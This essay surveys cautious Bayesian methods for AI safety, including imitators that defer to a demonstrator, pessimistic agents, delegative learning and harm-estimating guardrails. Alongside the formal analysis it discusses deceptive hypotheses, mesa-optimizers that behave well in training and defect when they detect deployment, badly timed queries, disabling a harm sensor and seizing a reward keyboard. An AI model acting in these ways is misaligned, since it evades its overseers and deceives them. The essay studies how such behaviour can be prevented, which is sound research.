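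*Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (Edwards, 1968) reports that people revise their opinions in the right direction, but need two to five observations to revise them as much as one observation should. By that approximation, people would put the probability of the mostly red bag between 0.66 and 0.84. Edwards thought the main cause was failure to combine evidence properly, since people understood what each chip meant by itself. In the earlier experiments reported in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966), conservatism was the same whatever the prior probabilities and decreased when each observation was less informative.

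Some statisticians make a similar adjustment on purpose. They raise the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

w(π | h) ∝ w(π) × (probability of the data under π)^η

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η below 1, so with η = 1/4, four observations count as one. Peter Grünwald recommends tempering when none of the hypotheses is true, because ordinary updating can then give high probability to bad ones.

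Unlike the minimum rule, tempering and human conservatism both change the learner's beliefs, and they don't necessarily make it behave more cautiously. Suppose again that the representative gives seven As and three Bs. Ordinary updating gives hypothesis 3 a weight of 0.08% and C a probability of 0.03% in the mixture. With tempering at η = 1/4, they are 3.2% and 1.3%. An imitator that samples from the mixture would then send C about forty times as often as after ordinary updating, despite the evidence that the representative doesn't use it.

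With the minimum rule, tempering has the opposite effect. If α = 0.01, ordinary updating removes hypothesis 3 from the top set after those ten answers, while tempering keeps it in. The imitator never sends C in either case, but with tempering it asks for help with 40% of the e-mails instead of 20%.

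## What if the learner's hypotheses are wrong, deceptive or too many to compute?

The limits on the imitator's behavior all assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption realizability and name it, along with the need for a good α, as a main weakness of their results. They concede that realizability is often unrealistic, because a computer model of a person will always differ from the person.

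### When every hypothesis makes the same mistake

Suppose answer B in the sales example offers a discount that the law forbids for public hospitals, so the representative never sends B to them. None of the three hypotheses depends on who the client is. With α = 0.05, the minimum for B is therefore 0.2 for every client, including hospitals, and the imitator offers one hospital in five an illegal discount without asking.

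More evidence can make this error more frequent. When the learner asks about a hospital, the representative sends A, which is evidence for hypothesis 1 under Bayes' rule. Once the other hypotheses have dropped out, the imitator sends B to 30% of hospitals, and θ is zero because no hypothesis in the top set disagrees. If one client in a hundred is a hospital, the imitator makes about three illegal offers in every thousand e-mails without asking about any of them.

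One hypothesis in the top set that gave B zero probability for hospitals would be enough to prevent this. The minimum rule can work when the true hypothesis looks unlikely, but not when it is missing.

Cohen and colleagues don't analyse hypotheses that are only approximately right. They think it plausible that if the best available approximation rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it either. The argument that keeps the truth in the top set does give a good approximation some protection. Suppose the best hypothesis never understates the demonstrator's probability for an action by more than a factor of 1 + ε. If it were exactly right, the inverse of its weight couldn't rise on average. Now it can, but by no more than a factor of 1 + ε with each of her answers. The chance that it drops out within n answers is then at most

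(1 + ε)ⁿ × α/w

where w is its own prior weight. In the travel agency, α/w is about one in 190 million. With errors of up to 1% and the 487 questions of an average run, the limit rises to about one in 1.5 million. After about 1,900 answers it reaches 100% and guarantees nothing.

The approximation must stay in the top set, but it must also not overstate the probability of actions the demonstrator never takes. Many statistical models do overstate it, because they give every action at least a small chance. If every hypothesis in the top set gives an insulting e-mail a probability of 0.1%, so does the imitator, and it has a 63% chance of sending at least one insulting e-mail among 1,000. An agent trained for reward might even seek out such errors.

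*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* argues that imitation avoids the usual obstacle to realizability. A learner that models the whole world has to model itself, whereas an imitator can be bigger than the person it copies. Abram Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, replies that the number of hypotheses would still be hopelessly large. Even if his brain had only 100 neurons with 10 meaningful settings each, a collection sure to include an exact copy would need 10¹⁰⁰ hypotheses. This probably overstates the problem, since a hypothesis only has to match his choices, not his neurons. But a person's choices depend on everything they have read and remember, so a small collection is still unlikely to contain a perfect match.

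### How small should α be?

Even if the truth is among the hypotheses, the designer has to estimate its prior weight w to choose α. This is easy with N equally likely hypotheses, because w is 1/N.

Choosing α is much harder if the hypotheses are programs whose weights halve with each extra bit of length, because the designer has to guess the length of a program nobody has written. Suppose she guesses 1,000 bits and sets α a thousand times below the corresponding weight. If the true program is five bits longer than she guessed, the limit on the chance of losing it rises from 0.1% to about 3%. If it is ten bits longer, which is little more than one character of text, the limit exceeds 100%.

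The designer can leave a wider margin by choosing a smaller α. In the travel agency, making α a million times smaller added only about 180 questions. Michael Cohen, the first author of the 2022 paper, also pointed out in the discussion of the post that α requires only this one guess, so the designer doesn't have to estimate how many dangerous actions there are or how often the demonstrator takes them.

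Koen Holtman, a commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, described what could happen if α is too large. A machine has ten billion equally likely hypotheses about its demonstrator, who works alone with it and will smash it with a hammer if it misbehaves. Every false hypothesis predicts normal behaviour until she is distracted, and then an action that kills her. With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set holds 10,000 hypotheses, so the chance that it includes the true one is only one in a million. The top set almost certainly agrees on the fatal action, and the machine takes it without asking.

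When the false hypotheses later disagree, the machine asks the demonstrator, but she is dead, so it records her silence as a choice to do nothing. Eventually only hypotheses that predict this silence remain, and the machine does nothing too, matching its demonstrator perfectly. Holtman accepted that an α below one in ten billion would prevent this, because every hypothesis, including the true one, would start in the top set.

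### Hypotheses that are right until it matters

Holtman's false hypotheses make their mistake at the worst possible moment. Random errors would be unlikely to do this, but a collection of all programs includes some that simulate agents with goals of their own. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave an example in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. A program might simulate an alien civilisation that realises it is in a simulation. The aliens predict the demonstrator correctly so that Bayes' rule favours their program, then make a false prediction when it serves their purposes.

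AI researchers call an agent of this kind, which arises inside a learning system, a mesa-optimizer. Preventing such agents from pursuing the wrong goals is part of inner alignment. Demski argues that we should expect this problem because a rich collection of hypotheses contains some of these agents, and some of them will fit the data very well, as a hypothesis must for a powerful learning method to keep it.

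The minimum rule works the same way whether a hypothesis is wrong by accident or on purpose. While the truth is in the top set, a deceptive hypothesis can lower an action's minimum but can't raise it above the demonstrator's own probability of taking that action. If the hypothesis predicts that she will cause a disaster she would never cause, the learner asks her instead of causing it.

Such a hypothesis can still have some influence by making the learner ask. Suppose hypothesis 1 is true of the sales representative, and the only other hypothesis in the top set gives B a probability of 100%. The minima are then 0 for A and 0.3 for B, so she answers the remaining 70% of e-mails herself. Clients get A 49% of the time instead of 70%, and B 51% of the time instead of 30%. This can't last long, because the deceptive hypothesis is eliminated the first time she chooses A.

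Demski thinks the more serious danger is the timing of the questions. A deceptive hypothesis could make a self-driving car ask for help in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre, or make any learner ask when the answer is likely to be poor. Cohen and colleagues' comparison of whole histories doesn't cover this, because it assumes a fair setting, in which it makes no difference who chooses an action. The designer also can't keep the learner somewhere safe until the danger has passed, because a short program can specify an extremely late moment for its first mistake, and the longest possible delay grows faster than any computable function of the program's length.

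### A thousand hypotheses and a thousand dangerous decisions

The number of questions is also a problem. Paul Christiano described a hard case with N hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all the false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis is wrong and the rest are right.

With N = 1,000, the learner therefore sees roughly the same thing at every decision, where nearly all its hypotheses agree and one disagrees. The one that disagrees is usually wrong, but at one decision it is the only one that is right. The learner doesn't know which decision that will be, so it can't safely ignore any disagreement. Christiano concluded that it has to ask about all N decisions. More exactly, it has to ask until the true hypothesis is the one that disagrees, because her answer then eliminates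 all the others. If that decision is equally likely to be any of the thousand, the learner asks about 500 questions on average.

As with the hypotheses that each erred on a different day, the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the correct model. Christiano thought this weight was probably below 2 to the power −10¹⁴ for a correct model of a human, which would make the number of questions absurdly large.

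Cohen agreed about the worst case but thought it "pretty preposterous" in the real world. He expected most wrong hypotheses to fail early, as in the argument for initial training. He argued that if the learner's first observation were the paragraph he was writing, at least half of the hypotheses with more prior weight than the truth would have predicted something else. As long as observations keep ruling out hypotheses at this rate, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

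With Christiano's estimate, though, even the logarithm is 10¹⁴. Even if each answer multiplied the weight of the true hypothesis by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the learner would need a hundred billion answers to bring that weight close to one. Cohen's argument makes the problem much smaller, but it helps in practice only if the true hypothesis is far simpler than Christiano supposed.

Cohen also expected some deceptive hypotheses that predicted well to remain after the early failures. The number of questions would then depend on their prior weight relative to the truth's. He thought many would err at the same time, because some moments offer much more influence than others, so a single answer would eliminate them all. Spreading out their errors would exhaust the demonstrator's patience, but no individual hypothesis would benefit from contributing to this.

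Christiano replied that a moment when many hypotheses err is a bad time for deception, because the learner will almost certainly ask the demonstrator. He argued that if the demonstrator will answer only a billion questions and there are a billion competent deceptive hypotheses, the learner will fail to ask at one or more of the billion best opportunities for deception. Cohen answered that the learner doesn't have to decide in advance when to ask, because disagreement among the hypotheses prompts the question.

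Cohen and Christiano made different assumptions about the demonstrator. If she answers every question the rule produces, Cohen is right that no deceptive hypothesis determines the learner's actions while the true hypothesis is in the top set. Christiano's argument applies if she stops after a billion questions. Cohen said he cared about the long-run share of decisions that needed a question, not the total number of questions.

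### Can a deceptive hypothesis be simpler than the truth?

A prior that favours short programs gives deceptive programs less weight than honest ones if the deceptive programs are longer, as Cohen expected. A deceptive program has to work out what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to give a false answer. Removing the second part should leave a shorter program that is honest.

Christiano objected that a program can be shorter than one it contains, because it can generate the longer program and then run it. A deceptive program might simulate an agent that finds an efficient way to predict a human, and so be shorter than an honest program, which might have to describe the human in full. Christiano added that if Cohen were right, the designer could avoid deception without the minimum rule by using the shortest program that fits the data. Cohen agreed. He thought deceptive programs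 were probably longer, but he was studying the problem in case he was wrong.

Demski gives two further reasons for doubt. A program that predicts people already has to describe goals and planning, so it may need little extra code to have goals and plans of its own. A short piece of added code may even be enough to turn any honest program into a deceptive one. Deceptive programs would then be only slightly longer than honest ones, so their length wouldn't rule them out.

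Small differences in length have enormous effects on prior weight. Christiano said that if the models are a trillion bits long, he wouldn't be surprised if the honest one needed 100 bits more than a deceptive one. That difference is one part in ten billion, but it makes the honest model's prior weight smaller than the deceptive one's by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Cohen pointed out that one deceptive hypothesis with a very large prior weight isn't a problem, since a single question stops it. Christiano replied that there would be many. If a deceptive program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, padding it with meaningless bits produces around 2¹⁰⁰ variants that are still no longer than the honest program.

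Christiano showed that Cohen's argument is inconclusive, but neither showed which kind of program is shorter. Both relied on intuition to estimate the difference in length.

### Asking only when the vote is close

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a different rule, which can require far fewer questions. She assumed that the demonstrator always acts the same way after the same history and has only two actions, 0 and 1. She also assumed that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that all the deceptive hypotheses together have a prior weight of at most ε. The learner discards any hypothesis with a prior weight below δ.

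At each step, the learner considers only the hypotheses that have made no mistakes so far. It adds up the prior weights of those that predict 0 and, separately, of those that predict 1. It takes the action with the larger total if the totals differ by more than ε or the smaller one is zero, and otherwise it asks.

Deceptive hypotheses can contribute at most ε to either total. If action 0 leads by more than ε, it would still lead if the learner removed all of them. Kosoy assumes that asking is safe and that any prediction based only on honest hypotheses is safe.

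Her estimate of the number of questions has two parts. While the remaining weight is much larger than ε, the learner asks only if the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half of the weight. This takes about log(1/ε) questions. Once the remaining weight is close to ε, at most about ε/δ hypotheses are left, and each answer eliminates at least one. The total is therefore of the order of

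log(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε at one in a thousand and δ at one in a million, this comes to about a thousand questions, whereas the minimum rule could need up to a million. In Christiano's case, the learner asks no fewer questions, because all the hypotheses but one are bad and the bad ones have nearly all the weight. Neither action can then lead by more than ε, so the learner asks whenever there is any disagreement.

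The rule also offers less protection than the minimum rule. A large enough majority can outvote a true hypothesis, and the rule assumes that the majority's honest mistakes are harmless. Kosoy herself had called a similar assumption "cheating", since a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a harmless hypothesis.

Christiano agreed that her rule settled how many questions a Bayesian learner asks when the demonstrator doesn't behave randomly. For random demonstrators he expected something like ε²/δ², which would raise the thousand questions to a million. Cohen was less sure that the result would extend to them. With random behaviour, a probability of error can shrink towards zero while its sum over time grows without limit.

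Nobody derived a value for ε/δ. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that it was 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Kosoy at first argued that if it were that large, the learner would probably be inside a deceptive simulation, but she later withdrew this. A hypothesis has to specify both how the world works and where in it the learner's data come from. A hypothesis in which simulated agents target important decisions would explain in few bits why this learner faces one, even if the explanation is false. Kosoy suggested a prior that lets every hypothesis specify the location of such a learner in few bits. Christiano worried that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior.

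### From a posterior to an ensemble

Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", initially objected that Cohen and colleagues had assumed the whole problem away by making their learner a perfect Bayesian. Shah agreed that the paper mostly left out what makes the problem hard in practice, but thought the objection went too far. He explained that Bayesian updating represents the training process and can select a deceptive model just as real training can. The minimum rule prevents that model from taking control with some probability. Hubinger withdrew the objection but still thought most of the danger lay in how real training differs from Bayesian updating.

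An exact posterior is usually impossible to compute. The travel agency is an exception because each client's taste for one feature is independent of the others. The learner can therefore represent all 531,441 hypotheses with 36 numbers, three weights for each of the twelve client-feature pairs. Programs don't split into independent parts like this. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, the length of about a dozen characters of text, and the learner would have to run every one of them to see which had predicted the demonstrator correctly. Limiting how long each program may run makes the posterior computable in principle, but there are still too many programs to run.

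Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which changes one network a little at a time to improve its fit to the data. This produces a single network rather than a weighted list of hypotheses. Hubinger compared this to keeping only the hypothesis with the most posterior weight, and a learner that did so would never ask for help, like the sales imitator with α = 0.5.

A learner can approximate a top set by training several networks from different random starting points and treating them as the leading hypotheses. It can then apply the minimum rule to the networks, or just ask whenever they disagree by more than a fixed amount.

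EnsembleDAgger (Menda and colleagues, 2019) is an early example. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the program defers to the demonstrator if the networks in its ensemble disagree enough, or if its own action is too far from hers by a distance measure the designers choose. Otherwise it takes its own action, even when it has hers, so that it encounters a wider range of situations. Menda and colleagues found that this made the program more robust in environments that restart. Comparing the two actions can catch a mistake that all the networks share, but the program has to get the demonstrator's action first.

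Without that comparison, the ensemble may agree only because its members learned in the same way. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues explain in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in fundamentally different ways, and so behave differently in new situations. Suppose all the angry clients in the recordings wrote in capitals, and the representative offered them refunds. Ten networks might all learn to offer refunds to people who write in capitals, because capitals are easier to detect than anger. They would then agree on the wrong response to a furious client who writes in lower case. A model that recognised anger would fit the recordings equally well, but if no training run finds such a model, no member of the ensemble will disagree.

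In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Vlad Mikulik raised this worry about networks with correlated errors. Cohen agreed, and said he claimed only a theoretical solution, for idealised Bayesian reasoning. Hubinger cited evidence that large networks trained in the same way differ little, and expected larger ones to differ even less. Cohen was more hopeful about future methods, because he thought a generally intelligent system would have to compare many explanations, as scientists do, and so would find any hypothesis a person could think of.

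A large ensemble can be little better than a single model if its training runs tend to succeed or fail together. If each run had an independent 10% chance of producing a trustworthy model, ten runs would have a 65% chance of producing at least one, and 44 runs would have a 99% chance. But Demski thinks almost all of our uncertainty is about whether the training method works at all, rather than whether it works on a particular run. In the extreme case, the method either always works or never does, so 44 runs require 44 times as much training but still have only a 10% chance of producing a trustworthy model.

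Kosoy suggested training a single network to recognise its own uncertainty. The network would practise in a huge number of artificial worlds where the designers know the true probabilities. It would get nothing for asking, a small reward for an accurate prediction, and a penalty if it gave any outcome much too high a probability. Like the minimum rule, this scoring discourages overestimates, but the network would have to learn to be cautious.

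Hubinger replied that a deceptive network could behave well throughout training and change only when it saw something the designers couldn't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. Kosoy answered that the network can't tell training from reality if the real world is drawn from the same distribution as the artificial worlds used in training. Hubinger thought any competitive system would have access to text from the internet, which would let it tell the difference. But he agreed that this was the difficulty if realizability meant what Kosoy had described.

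## Does pessimism about outcomes have the same effect?

The imitator predicts what the demonstrator would do, but not what happens afterwards. It avoids answer C because she might never send it, whether or not the client would mind. The agent that Cohen and Hutter described in 2020 instead predicts how much reward each plan would bring, and is cautious about those predictions. It can also defer to a demonstrator, and it too tends to avoid what she would never do. But it doesn't copy her, and it can learn to do better than she does.

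### Choosing the plan with the best worst case

The agent's hypotheses are world-models. Given a history and an action, a world-model assigns probabilities to what the agent will observe next and to its reward, a number between 0 and 1. The value of a plan under a model is the average reward the model predicts for it, with later rewards counting for less. At each step, the agent does the following:

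1. Update the weights of the world-models by Bayes' rule and rank them.
2. Keep the heaviest models until together they hold more than a share β (beta) of the total weight.
3. Find each plan's worst-case value, the lowest value that any of these leading models gives it, and pick the plan for which this is highest.
4. Draw one world-model and one model of the demonstrator at random, according to their posterior weights, and calculate the value of letting that demonstrator act in that world.
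5. Defer to the real demonstrator if this value exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own plan by more than a random positive amount, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Otherwise, take the plan's next action.

Step 3 is the maxmin rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler used to explain Ellsberg's urns. Suppose an agent doing the sales representative's job has three world-models and three plans for a group of clients:

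| Plan | Model 1 (weight 0.6) | Model 2 (0.3) | Model 3 (0.1) | Average value | Worst case, β = 0.85 | Worst case, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual offer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Discount | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| New contract | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.8 | 0 |

An agent that maximised average value would choose the new contract. The pessimistic agent with β = 0.85 would too, because it considers only models 1 and 2. With β = 0.95 it also considers model 3, under which the new contract brings no reward, so it chooses the usual offer.

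Now suppose the agent is certain that the representative would give the discount. With β = 0.95, its own plan has a worst-case value of 0.5. Her plan is worth 0.7 if the agent draws model 1 in step 4, and 0.6 if it draws model 2. Cohen and Hutter suggest drawing the random amount uniformly between 0 and 2, so the agent defers 10% of the time when her lead is 0.2 and 5% of the time when it is 0.1. The overall chance of deferring is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 7.5%. The pessimistic agent sometimes asks because she might earn more than the worst-case value of its own plan, whereas the imitator would never ask because it has no doubt about what she would do.

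The number 1 − β plays a similar role to the imitator's α, since any model with a weight above 1 − β is among the leading ones. But β doesn't limit how many models the agent has to consider. With a million equally likely models, β = 0.95 keeps more than 950,000 of them, whereas α = 0.05 would keep 20. The agent is therefore much less likely to exclude the true model when its belief is spread over many models, but it has to do much more computation.

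### As good as the demonstrator, eventually

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true world-model and the demonstrator's policy, and that true rewards never fall below some small positive number. They prove that, with probability one, the value of the agent's plan is in the long run at least as high as the value of letting the demonstrator act. They also prove that the probability of deferring to her goes to zero. Both results hold for any β.

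In rough outline, if she could keep earning more than the agent, step 5 would keep sending decisions to her, and the agent would keep seeing the results of acting as she does. Its leading models would learn to predict those results correctly, so the worst-case value of acting as she does would approach its true value. Because the agent picks the plan with the highest worst-case value, it couldn't keep choosing a plan worse than hers.

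This result does not bound how long the pessimistic agent takes to catch up or how often it defers in the meantime. Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general. By contrast, the imitator's expected number of queries grows no faster than the number of steps to the power 2/3.

The comparison also starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has already driven every client away can still pass. The result therefore does not cover irreversible mistakes.

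### Events without precedent

Theorem 11 deals with irreversible mistakes. It concerns any event that has never happened so far, such as someone signing a contract in the firm's name. The chance that the agent ever makes the event happen for the first time by an action of its own is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E × w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true world-model, and c_E is the prior weight of a more pessimistic copy of that model, divided by w. The copy behaves like the true world until the event happens, after which the reward is zero forever.

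The proof goes as follows:

1. The agent's collection contains every world-model that a program can run within certain limits of time and memory. If a program can check for the event within those limits, the copy is in the collection too.
2. Until the event happens, the true world and the copy make the same predictions. Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor, so the copy always has c_E times the weight of the truth.
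3. The inverse of the truth's weight doesn't rise on average, as in the proof for the imitator. The copy's weight therefore stays above 1 − β forever, except with a probability of at most (1 − β)/(c_E × w).
4. While the copy is among the leading models, any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers any plan with a positive worst case, and if there is none, it defers.

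The designer doesn't have to name the event or know that it is bad. One value of β also covers many events, because all the copies keep their weight as long as the true model does. But the agent avoids harmless events that have never happened before for the same reason that it avoids disastrous ones.

β must be extremely close to 1. If w and c_E are both one in a million, the copy's prior weight is 10⁻¹², and keeping the chance of failure to 1% requires 1 − β = 10⁻¹⁴. An imitator whose true hypothesis had a weight of one in a million would need only α = 10⁻⁸, because it has to keep the truth in its top set, not a less likely variant. Initial training can raise w, as it can raise the weight of the imitator's true hypothesis, but it leaves c_E unchanged, so even with w close to one, 1 − β would have to be 10⁻⁸.

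A c_E of one in a million also assumes that the event is simple. If a program's weight halves with each extra bit, the description of the event can take up only about 20 bits, or two or three characters of text. An event that takes 100 bits to describe has a c_E of about 10⁻³⁰, so 1 − β would have to be 10⁻³⁸. Any given β therefore protects the agent from causing simple events but not complicated ones.

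An important special case is the event that the agent takes an action the demonstrator would never take. If a program can check for this event within the limits, the probability that it ever happens goes to zero as β approaches one. This is also the imitator's main guarantee. But a program that checks whether a person would ever do something may have to be almost as long as a model of that person, which would make c_E tiny.

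The theorem also offers limited protection against gambles, because an event in it depends on the history and the action just taken, not on what the action then leads to. Suppose an action has a 50% chance of causing an explosion. If the event is "an explosion has occurred", the agent can take the gamble, see the explosion and then defer, without violating the theorem. To protect against such gambles, the event has to be defined as "the agent does something that might cause an explosion", which is harder for a program to check.

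### A demonstrator who tosses a coin

Cohen and Hutter wondered whether a sufficiently pessimistic agent would become indistinguishable from its demonstrator, and found a simple counterexample. The only actions are heads and tails, and the demonstrator chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the demonstrator averages 0.75.

An imitator with a correct model of the demonstrator would choose heads half the time. The pessimistic agent must earn at least as much reward as she does in the long run, and Cohen and Hutter prove that its long-run share of heads is strictly above one half, however high β is. The share their proof guarantees is only slightly higher, about 50.07% if each reward counts for 1% less than the one before. But a patient observer comparing a fair coin with a slightly biased one can detect any lasting excess. The observer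 will eventually become 99% certain of a bias if the agent is acting, but probably never will if the demonstrator is.

This is consistent with Theorem 11, because the theorem makes an exception for actions the demonstrator chooses. The observer's becoming 99% certain is an unprecedented event that a program can easily check for by counting heads, so if β is high enough, the agent probably won't choose the toss that causes it. But the agent can bring the count close to the threshold and then defer to the demonstrator, and one of her own fair tosses will eventually complete the event.

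Preferring heads is harmless, but the same thing could happen with a series of discounts that ruins the firm. The agent could grant nearly all of them and leave the last to the representative, who might grant it without knowing how close the firm is to ruin. Theorem 11 therefore protects much better against events caused by a single action than against those that build up gradually.

The coin example also shows the agent's advantage over an imitator, which at best does as well as the person it copies. Cohen and Hutter expect a pessimistic agent to outperform a human in complex environments too, though they give only an informal argument. People often fail to exploit patterns that, given their observations, are 99% likely to be real, and an agent with β below 0.99 should exploit them. But if w and c_E are one in a million, Theorem 11 gives no protection to an agent with β = 0.99. For a 99%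 chance of avoiding an unprecedented event, an agent would need to ignore any pattern with more than about a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of being a coincidence, if relying on that pattern could leave it with nothing. How much better than a person such an agent could do is an open question.

### An adviser who never walks into a trap

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, obtained explicit rates by assuming a simpler world. This world has finitely many states, and the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent knows the reward in each state and has N equally likely hypotheses, each describing how the world works and what a human adviser does. A trap is a state that permanently lowers the reward the agent can earn. Kosoy points out that an agent that explores by trying random actions eventually falls into every trap it meets.

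The adviser must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state she must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some number ε. She can otherwise perform poorly. If ε is 1%, she might choose an optimal action only slightly more than one time in a hundred.

The agent draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its weight, follows the best plan under it for a fixed number of steps, and then draws again. Before each action, if any remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take that action, the agent lets her choose instead. It also discards every hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η, so that very small doubts don't prevent it from acting. The chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most η × (N − 1), a bound similar to the imitator's α/w.

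This check uses only part of the minimum rule. With the three original hypotheses about the sales representative, it would stop the agent from sending C, just as the minimum rule does. But if the agent's current plan favours B, the agent sends B every time, even though the representative sends it at most half the time under any hypothesis. How often she sends it doesn't matter, because an action she takes even rarely can't lead into a trap.

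Delegations become rare because each one is informative. When the agent delegates, hypotheses with at least η of the weight say that the adviser never takes the action in question, while others with at least η of the weight say that she takes it with a probability above ε. Her choice helps to tell them apart, and N equally likely hypotheses leave only a limited amount to learn. The expected number of delegations is of the order of

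ln N / (η × ε)

With N = 1,000, η = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 0.1, that is about seven million, ignoring the constant.

Kosoy measures performance by regret, the gap between what the agent earns and the most it could have earned from the start, so falling into a trap counts against it. If the future that matters becomes 10,000 times longer, her upper bound on average regret per step falls tenfold, but her upper bound on delegations rises tenfold. The regret bound also grows at least as fast as N to the power 3/2, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, and ignoring an unknown constant, it doesn't restrict the agent's regret at all unless that future is at least 10¹⁸ steps long.

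Always delegating is a safe fallback for the imitator, but it would not be here, because an adviser who rarely chooses the best action earns little reward. In their work on catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues instead want the learner to avoid disaster nearly as well as its mentor does. The payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding disaster, and these payoffs multiply over time. The learner never sees them and learns only from the mentor's answers.

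### Overestimating the chance of harm

A designer may care more about one kind of outcome than about reward in general. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks actions suggested by another program. Each hypothesis, or theory, predicts both the observations and the probability that an action will cause harm. The guardrail forms a top set of theories using the same rule for α as the imitator, then takes the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set gives. It rejects the action if that probability is above a chosen limit.

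If α is below δ × w, where w is the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest plausible probability of harm is never lower than the true probability, for any action at any time. The proof is the same as the proof that the demonstrator's true policy stays in the imitator's top set. The two rules correspond because giving harm its highest plausible probability means giving "no harm" its lowest.

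Suppose three theories with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an action a 1%, 2% and 30% chance of causing harm. The weighted average is 4.2%, so a guardrail that used the average and a limit of 10% would let the action through. With α = 0.05, the cautious guardrail uses the third theory's 30% and rejects the action. With α = 0.2, it drops the third theory, uses 2% and accepts the action.

If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the guardrail can instead use the theory with the highest product of weight and probability of harm. Here that is again the third theory, at 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. With enough data, this theory never understates the risk, but the result doesn't specify how much data is enough. When the observations aren't independent, for example because an agent's actions affect what it sees, the corresponding limit is 0.03 divided by δ × w. With δ at 1%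 and w at one in a million, the limit is three million, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten on-or-off features, and an unknown subset of them determines the arm's average payout, so there are 1,024 theories. The machine explodes if a payout is too high, which makes the most rewarding arms the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm.

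Over 10,000 episodes for each setting, the cautious guardrail rejected few actions when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so explosions were rare and reward was low. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average of all the theories, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the opposite. The test therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the worst case to the average. However, the test used a small world in which the average is easy to calculate, and the guarantee for the cautious guardrail applies only if α is below about one in a thousand.

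The risk limit for each action also has to account for repeated actions. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10%, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

A rejection produces no new evidence, unlike the imitator's questions. The guardrail may therefore keep rejecting a harmless action indefinitely if a simple theory fits all the data but wrongly implies that the action is harmful. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might solve it, as in Cohen and Hutter's agent.

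This kind of caution can help when the evidence fits two interpretations of harm. Suppose a sensor records harm. While it works, a theory about actual harm and a theory about recorded harm make the same predictions, so no data can separate them. With a small enough α, both stay in the top set, and the guardrail can reject disabling the sensor because doing so is harmful under one of them. This works only until the sensor first fails, since false records then favour the wrong theory. Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about an agent whose operator types in its reward. Seizing the keyboard has a poor worst case if the reward depends on the operator's satisfaction in one of the leading models. They offer this only as a plausible motivation for pessimism.

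Later work in this line relies less on the worst case. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which weighs competing explanations by how well they fit the data and how simple they are, to avoid the overconfidence of settling on one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops its prediction component. The paper's guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm by more than a set factor, compared with giving no answer. The prediction approximates the whole posterior rather than its most cautious member. In the example with three theories, it would be close to 4.2%, even if the third theory were true.

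The 2024 guarantee and the 2026 argument address different problems. The guarantee assumes exact posteriors and protects against misreading the data. The 2026 argument concerns a trained network that might understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. It gives this a low probability, assuming that such networks are rare among those training could produce and that training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. It doesn't cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data, so it doesn't replace the cautious bound.

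### What each method has to know

| Method | What it has to know | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| The imitator's minimum rule | A collection of policies that includes the demonstrator's | Actions she would never take |
| Cohen and Hutter | The rewards it receives, and collections that include the true world and the demonstrator's policy | Causing a simple enough event for the first time |
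| Kosoy | The reward in every state, a finite list of worlds and advisers that includes the true pair, and that the adviser avoids traps | Permanent loss of future reward |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | A collection of theories that includes one which is right about both the data and harm | Actions with more than a chosen risk of harm |

Imitation requires the least knowledge of the world, since the imitator never has to predict what a client will do or determine what counts as a good result. But it depends entirely on the demonstrator's judgement and can't improve on it.

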